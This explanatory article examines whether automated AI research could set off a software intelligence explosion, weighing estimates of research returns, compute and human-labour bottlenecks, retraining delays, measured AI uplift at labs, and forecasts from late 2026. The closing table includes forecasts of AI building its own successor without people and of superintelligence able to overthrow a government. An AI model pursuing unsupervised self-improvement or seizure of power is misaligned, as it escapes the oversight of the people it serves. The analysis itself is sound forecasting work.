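At recent rates, better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

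The value of λ in this example is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Jones's model assumes that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. The return on research would be the same, about 1.39, if λ and β were both lower in proportion, but the acceleration would be much slower:

| λ | β | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Total gain in software quality | Time |
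|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 8.5 | about 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | about 4,000-fold | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 24 | about 15 million-fold | 44 months |

So r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Even when r is above 1, progress can accelerate so gradually that software reaches its limits before progress becomes much faster.

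### More researchers or better ones

Software can improve by needing less compute to run or by becoming more capable. The assumption that effort is proportional to A fits the first kind of improvement much better, because the same chips can run more copies of a model that needs less compute.

A company that can train a given model with half the computing power will probably use the savings to train a more capable one. This gives it better AI researchers, but not necessarily more of them. To keep the equation simple, GovAI assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, and calls this assumption "potentially questionable".

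The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly for progress to keep accelerating. With r at 1.39, each doubling of training efficiency has to add at least 65% to the effective workforce. If it adds only 50%, progress slows down even though r is above 1. But a more capable model might be worth more than the assumption implies, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

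The existing estimates of r for AI are based on training. Nobody knows whether research into making models cheaper to run has similar returns. A full estimate would combine both kinds of returns, but researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a cheaper model against a better one.

### Estimates of r for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, the open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each update adds, and the researchers converted these points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

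For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of different people publishing relevant papers. They began with a wide range of possible values for r and used that rate to narrow it.

| Field | What improvement means | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | less computing time for the same strength | 0.58 to 1.07 |
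| Computer vision | less computing power to train an image classifier | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | less practice to learn a task | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | less computing time | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits | less computing time | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The central estimate for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives the range in the table. The central estimates for the other four are all above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because the chess data are the best, and concludes that the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration from software alone is not strong.

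Even the chess estimate is shaky. Erdil and colleagues could not separate the effect of more testing on the program's improvement from the effect of promising improvements on the amount of testing. Chess programs may also be a poor guide to AI research, since their developers work on one narrow task.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill looked at AI more directly. They also counted authors of papers, and their central estimates of r for three fields of AI research, which the 17-month example uses, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But GovAI reports the 90% ranges as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could easily be below 1 in two of the three fields.

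Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 Forethought paper that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. Davidson later estimated that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten (*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, 2025). Five doublings correspond to a gap of 0.2 between λ and β, about half the gap in GovAI's example.

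A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that this ratio equals r if both have grown steadily. They cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If training efficiency grew threefold a year, r was between 1.0 and 1.6. If it grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r was between 2.1 and 3.3.

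Those figures count only people. The number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. If total effort grew that fast, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of only about 0.9. Erdil and colleagues also found that dividing growth rates probably overstates the return in chess by a lot.

There are several known sources of error:

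- Computing power grew throughout the period that the estimates cover. Some gains credited to researchers may have depended on it, as the gains from transformers did, so r could be lower if the number of chips stayed fixed.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Including them would raise r. Epoch AI also thinks some analyses have used figures for software progress that are too low.
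- Counts of authors miss people in neighbouring fields whose ideas matter, and include people whose papers made no difference. This could bias r in either direction.
- The equation has mostly described industries that grow by a few per cent a year. An economist's fit to such an industry may say little about a research workforce that doubles every month.

Based on these estimates, r for AI software is probably near 1, and more likely above it than below. That makes acceleration plausible, but a modest correction to the estimates in either direction could change the answer.

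### Whether falling productivity defeats the argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad draws on evidence that ideas get harder to find. If each further gain in chips or crops has taken more research than the last, he argues, we should expect the same in AI, so self-improving systems would find it harder and harder to improve. He also argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion haven't shown why growth would keep accelerating anyway.

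Thorstad is right that AI research will probably get harder, but that doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. The outcome depends on how much extra effort each doubling of the technology requires and how much it supplies. If AI systems do all the research and effort is proportional to software quality, each doubling supplies 100% more. This table shows how much is needed to keep growth steady:

| Field | r | Extra effort needed for each doubling |
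|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | about 4.8 | 16% |
| AI software, average of three fields | about 1.4 | 65% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 130% |
| American economy | 0.32 | 770% |

Chips are a standard example of falling research productivity, but the extra effort they have needed is small compared with the gain. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical calculation, researchers run on the chips they design, and an endless series of doublings takes 36 months if the difficulty never rises. If each doubling needs 16% more thinking than the last, the series takes about 43 months, so the 18-fold fall in productivity would have made little difference in that case.

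The return on chip researchers alone must be lower than 4.8, though, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people.

Thorstad's objection is much stronger if AI software resembles chess programs or the economy as a whole. Each doubling would then require more extra effort than it supplied, and progress would slow.

Even so, AI progress might slow down from a very high speed. GovAI estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. If an expert-level AI needs no more computing power per token than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

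Suppose automation multiplies the research workforce by a thousand, and that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, which gives the same r as chess. Progress at first becomes about 32 times as fast. Each doubling of software quality slows it by about 7%, but after a thousandfold improvement it is still about 16 times as fast as before automation. So if research needed only thinking, a fast takeoff would be possible even with r below 1, although the acceleration could not sustain itself. Research also needs chips for experiments, and perhaps people for some tasks, so the real speed-up would be smaller.

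Yudkowsky had a different explanation for falling research productivity. He argued that when a field hires many more people, the average contribution may fall even if the field's problems get no harder. The most capable and committed people would probably have joined anyway, so each newcomer adds less.

In the equation, dilution means a low λ rather than a high β. We can't distinguish the two from records of how fast a field and its workforce grew, because those records give only r, the ratio of λ to β. An r of 0.83 fits a λ of 1 with a β of 1.2, or a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.6. If λ was 0.5 for human researchers because later recruits were less able, it might be higher for AI researchers, since the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. If λ were 1 and β were still 0.6, r would be about 1.7.

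But if λ was low because researchers duplicated one another's work, copies of a single AI could have the same problem or a worse one. Dilution also can't explain everything. If it had halved the effect of extra researchers in the American economy, so that λ was 0.5, removing it would raise r only from 0.32 to 0.64. Yudkowsky's explanation is a good reason not to apply human figures directly to AI, but it isn't evidence that r is above 1.

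### How far software could improve

An r above 1 can't last forever. In GovAI's example, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the equation then implies infinitely many further doublings in the next 1.7 months, so software must reach some limit before those 1.7 months are over.

The distance to the limit on software improvement matters most if the acceleration is gradual. With a gap of 0.39 between λ and β, progress becomes ten times as fast once software is about 370 times as good. Under Davidson's central estimate, software has to double five times for each doubling of the pace of progress, so the same tenfold speedup requires software 100,000 times as good. If software could improve only 10,000-fold, progress would reach ten times its original pace in the first case but not in the second.

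Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance to this limit, the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel, and r. In a post about the paper, they guess that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

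They use "progress" to mean progress at recent rates from both software and computing power, but software would have to produce all of it. If training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, three years' progress is equivalent to a 2,500-fold gain in software, and ten years' progress to a gain of about 200 billion-fold. This difference explains why they think the larger jump is much less likely, even if r stays above 1 for a while.

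### The time it takes to retrain

Many discoveries help an AI company only when it trains a new model, and training the most advanced models now takes about three months. In GovAI's example, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks, so the AI researchers would be making discoveries faster than the company could train new models that use them.

Forethought argues that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. A company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. If five doublings of efficiency would otherwise double the pace of research, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

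Retraining causes a larger delay if progress would otherwise speed up very quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. The delay would also be larger if companies couldn't split training across enough chips to finish it sooner.

Forethought's simple simulations give longer delays because they begin with AI taking over research suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. In one simulation, software quality reaches infinity after 5 months if no retraining is needed. With continual retraining, it takes 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. If AI took over more gradually, companies would have time to shorten their training runs, and the delay would be closer to 20%.

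A company can improve its AI without training a new model by giving it better tools or instructions, making it cheaper to run, or training it further. If enough progress came from such changes, long training runs would matter much less. If not, and if training a new model still takes about three months when AI takes over the research, Forethought thinks the whole acceleration is unlikely to take less than ten months. Ten months would still be a fast takeoff, but a takeoff within days or weeks would need much shorter training runs or large gains without training a new model.

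## What could hold the feedback back, and how strong it is now

Besides thinking, AI research requires chips to test ideas and, for now, people to do the work that AI can't. If either stays scarce, millions of AI researchers may achieve much less than the research equation implies. Economists have recently tried to measure these limits and how much AI already speeds up its own development. Their central estimates of the feedback's strength are close to or below what self-sustaining acceleration requires, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

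### When one input runs short

Suppose each new idea takes one researcher a day to think through and then occupies all of a company's chips for a day. The company can test 365 ideas a year, whether it has one researcher or a thousand. The extra researchers can help only by choosing better ideas or finding ways to test them on fewer chips.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% compared with the price of computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort is

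F = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, and both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If labour grows while computing power stays at 1, research effort grows as follows:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
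| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for a company whose AI systems can do all the thinking but whose stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating whenever r, the return on research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2, because extra labour adds only half as much. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find, so that even a fixed team of people would keep speeding up, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

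A ceiling on research productivity can still be high. With σ at 0.9, unlimited labour would make research 512 times as productive, which could be enough for a fast takeoff even though the acceleration would eventually stop. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour would only double research productivity.

Chips may stay scarce for reasons unrelated to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

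### Two answers about experiments

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could see how far the companies moved towards it.

The first version of the model treats all research computing power alike and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and computing power would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the feedback.

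The second version counts experiments instead of calculations. As the best models get larger, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research computing power by the amount it used for training. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

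Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power, which is consistent with both answers. If the price of a calculation is what matters, they bought more computing power because it had become cheaper, as a factory does when it replaces workers with machines. But models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. If that price matters instead, companies spent more on computing power even as it became more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

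The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjusted it. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may define training differently, but a ratio this uncertain could easily have changed over a decade.

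The first answer is also less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, σ fell to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes. The second version indicated complements in every check. They also point out that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. These results are some reason to take the bottleneck seriously, though four companies is a very small sample.

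The strength of the feedback may depend heavily on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicted the full-scale result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to extrapolate stays fixed. If AI systems kept getting better at it, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments.

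### Choosing better experiments

An AI that chose experiments well would also need fewer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours.

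Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

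The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency. Quality doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ this much because progress on a problem slows as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.91 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that scores 10% higher at every point reaches 1 after only 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient even though its final score is just 1.1.

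Efficiency is the more relevant measure for the bottleneck, since a researcher who needs half as much chip time for the same result gains as much as one who gets a chip twice as fast. If the recent trend continued for a year, AI researchers could do 16 times as much with the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, assuming the trend continues. This raised the model's estimated chance of a singularity driven only by better research judgement from 51% to 88%.

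That is a long extrapolation from less than a year of data. The problems also had clear scores and quick feedback, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. An AI might excel at this kind of work and still waste a company's largest experiments on the wrong idea.

### More tasks, and cheaper work on each

Tadepalli models the other possible shortage, a shortage of people to do the work AI can't. In the usual research equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

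Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. So an AI that writes better code with the same computing power has become more efficient, but not more capable.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people limit research output. The table shows how much unlimited AI labour could multiply that output at most, if the number of people stays fixed and they move to the tasks that AI can't do. The letter σ now stands for how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another.

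| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ is 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

If only capability improves, the company runs short of AI labour instead. An AI that learned to do twice as many tasks without running more efficiently would have half as much computing power for each.

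Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As in the research equation, λ measures how much progress extra effort brings, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When AI technology improves by 1%, the work done per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that need people shrinks by μ%. Dividing by 1 − σ makes the second condition easier to meet, because a company can partly make up for scarce human work with extra AI work. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

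To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli compared two growth rates. The work a chip can do on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07, which is barely enough, and its 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. Counting chips for experiments as a research input too, at a growth rate Tadepalli treats as the top of the range, would lower the ratio to 0.8.

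Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so estimating the capability returns takes more steps. Tadepalli started from the growth since 2023 in METR's measure of the task length AI can handle, and attributed 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli then estimated how much research consists of long tasks, using 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. In that set, each doubling of the task length AI can handle removes about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

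The 60% depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling would have removed only about 30%, and the capability returns would have been about 1.4. The value of 0.61 for σ comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, and no one has estimated σ directly for research tasks.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. In 7%, the reverse happened, and in the remaining 7%, both fell short. The median capability return was only 2.01, because many of the ranges extend further below the central value than above it. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for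 the inputs.

The simulations are more useful for showing that the growth rate of efficiency is the most important thing to measure. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. When the simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency grew, acceleration occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. But the estimates of this growth rate that Tadepalli combined range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

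The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a lack of it would hold research back, and it makes acceleration look easier than it may be. It also assumes that some tasks always need people, although the share of such tasks can shrink towards zero. If an AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as cheaper work on that one task, which may make acceleration look harder than it is.

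### What a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues avoid dividing research into tasks. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes each time a company's best model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how large that gain has to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return on research × extra research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

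They set the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both grew about threefold a year. The last quantity is about 6.5, which means a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points and a full point requires roughly 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace after a 15% gain takes about 15% more research effort. Each point therefore has to make research about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5) for the next point to come as quickly.

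For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each point added about 9% to productivity (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

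The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate", and it describes engineers' work, which is only part of what research needs. In a wider survey by METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2% to 4% per point.

But an average can conceal a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first ten points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised this to four times. Each early point would then have added about 4% and each later one about 18%, which is above the threshold. Nobody knows whether this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

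The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, Epoch AI's highest estimate, the return on research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

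Randomised experiments could replace some of this guesswork. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the two models were no more than about four index points apart, this speed-up would meet the 15% threshold on this task. But making a program run faster is unusually easy to check, and much of the work in a whole research project is harder to check.

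### How much research AI does already

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

Tadepalli describes how Anthropic arrived at such figures. It sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, rated how far AI had automated each kind, and weighted each by the staff time it took. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain.

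By Tadepalli's formula, automating 26% of tasks can multiply research output by at most 1.35 to 2.2, even if the AI's part takes no time. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with tasks it can't do alone, which the formula doesn't include. The increase from 1% is more striking than the level, because the maximum gain rises steeply as the share approaches 100%.

Cunningham and colleagues collect other published figures from Anthropic. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because AI may write longer programs or work on less important ones. Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. This fits the TasteVal results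 and suggests that AI now does more than carry out people's ideas.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

An AI could become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, perhaps one that includes programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

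Broad abilities accelerate along with algorithms only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose the narrow loop has a total strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1. Suppose also that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.3%, perhaps because the AI lacks data about the relevant work. The strength for broad abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold. The AI's usefulness in most jobs would then not accelerate, even though algorithmic progress would.

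The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects something similar in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. That would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the resulting models very different in kind.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies that improvements in learning algorithms tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods now work in many fields.

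Patel also doubts that a shortage of data would keep progress narrow. In a study that Patel helped to fund, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and generate text, which automated researchers could also do. This argument is good for skills that people have written about at length, but weaker for skills that leave little text behind. Patel concedes that a system able to solve famous open problems in mathematics still can't edit videos for the podcast.

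Even acceleration confined to a narrow area may not last long. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement reduces the total from 100 to 55, and another reduces it to 50.5. Further improvement to the second stage can never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. It can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stall until AI learns to improve the other stage.

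A spurt can also end because a method approaches a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI seems likely to help most with this kind of work, because a faster program is easy to recognise. New model designs have much more room for improvement, but testing them takes longer and needs more chips. The start of a takeoff might therefore look the same as a spurt that is about to end.

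### Forecasts in late 2026

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion. Naam thinks that real research is harder than the benchmarks AI does so well on, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Companies may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

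That last point would explain how AI can do more and more research without speeding up progress much. But Cunningham and colleagues found a gap of less than a factor of two, between 9% and 15%, which is well below Naam's factor of five to ten. METR's survey would put the gap at a factor of about 3.5 to 7, so the size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much engineers exaggerate in their reports. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and asks for better data.

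Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, takes nearly the opposite view. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. AI research has many such checks, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic, as evidence that AI is already greatly speeding up progress. Patel expects that once AI does the research, one year will bring as much progress as the years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

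GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and at recent rates, six years of larger training runs and better algorithms amount to a gain of about six million times. Given the measured returns, it is very uncertain whether better software alone could produce a gain that large.

Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of r for chess and other software, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This caution fits the research on chess, where the best-measured value of r was below 1. Erdil's opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

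METR's assessment of Anthropic led many other people to reconsider their forecasts, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Among the recent forecasts is one from Paul Christiano, who had defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of it, which the table includes with two older forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues collected:

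| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | August 2025 | Effective computing power grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| AI experts | August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI that could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | about 33% |
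| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same as Erdil | over 50% |

These people disagree less than the percentages suggest, because they are forecasting different events. For example, Clark's forecast could come true without Erdil's if an AI built its own successor but each new generation was only slightly better than the last.
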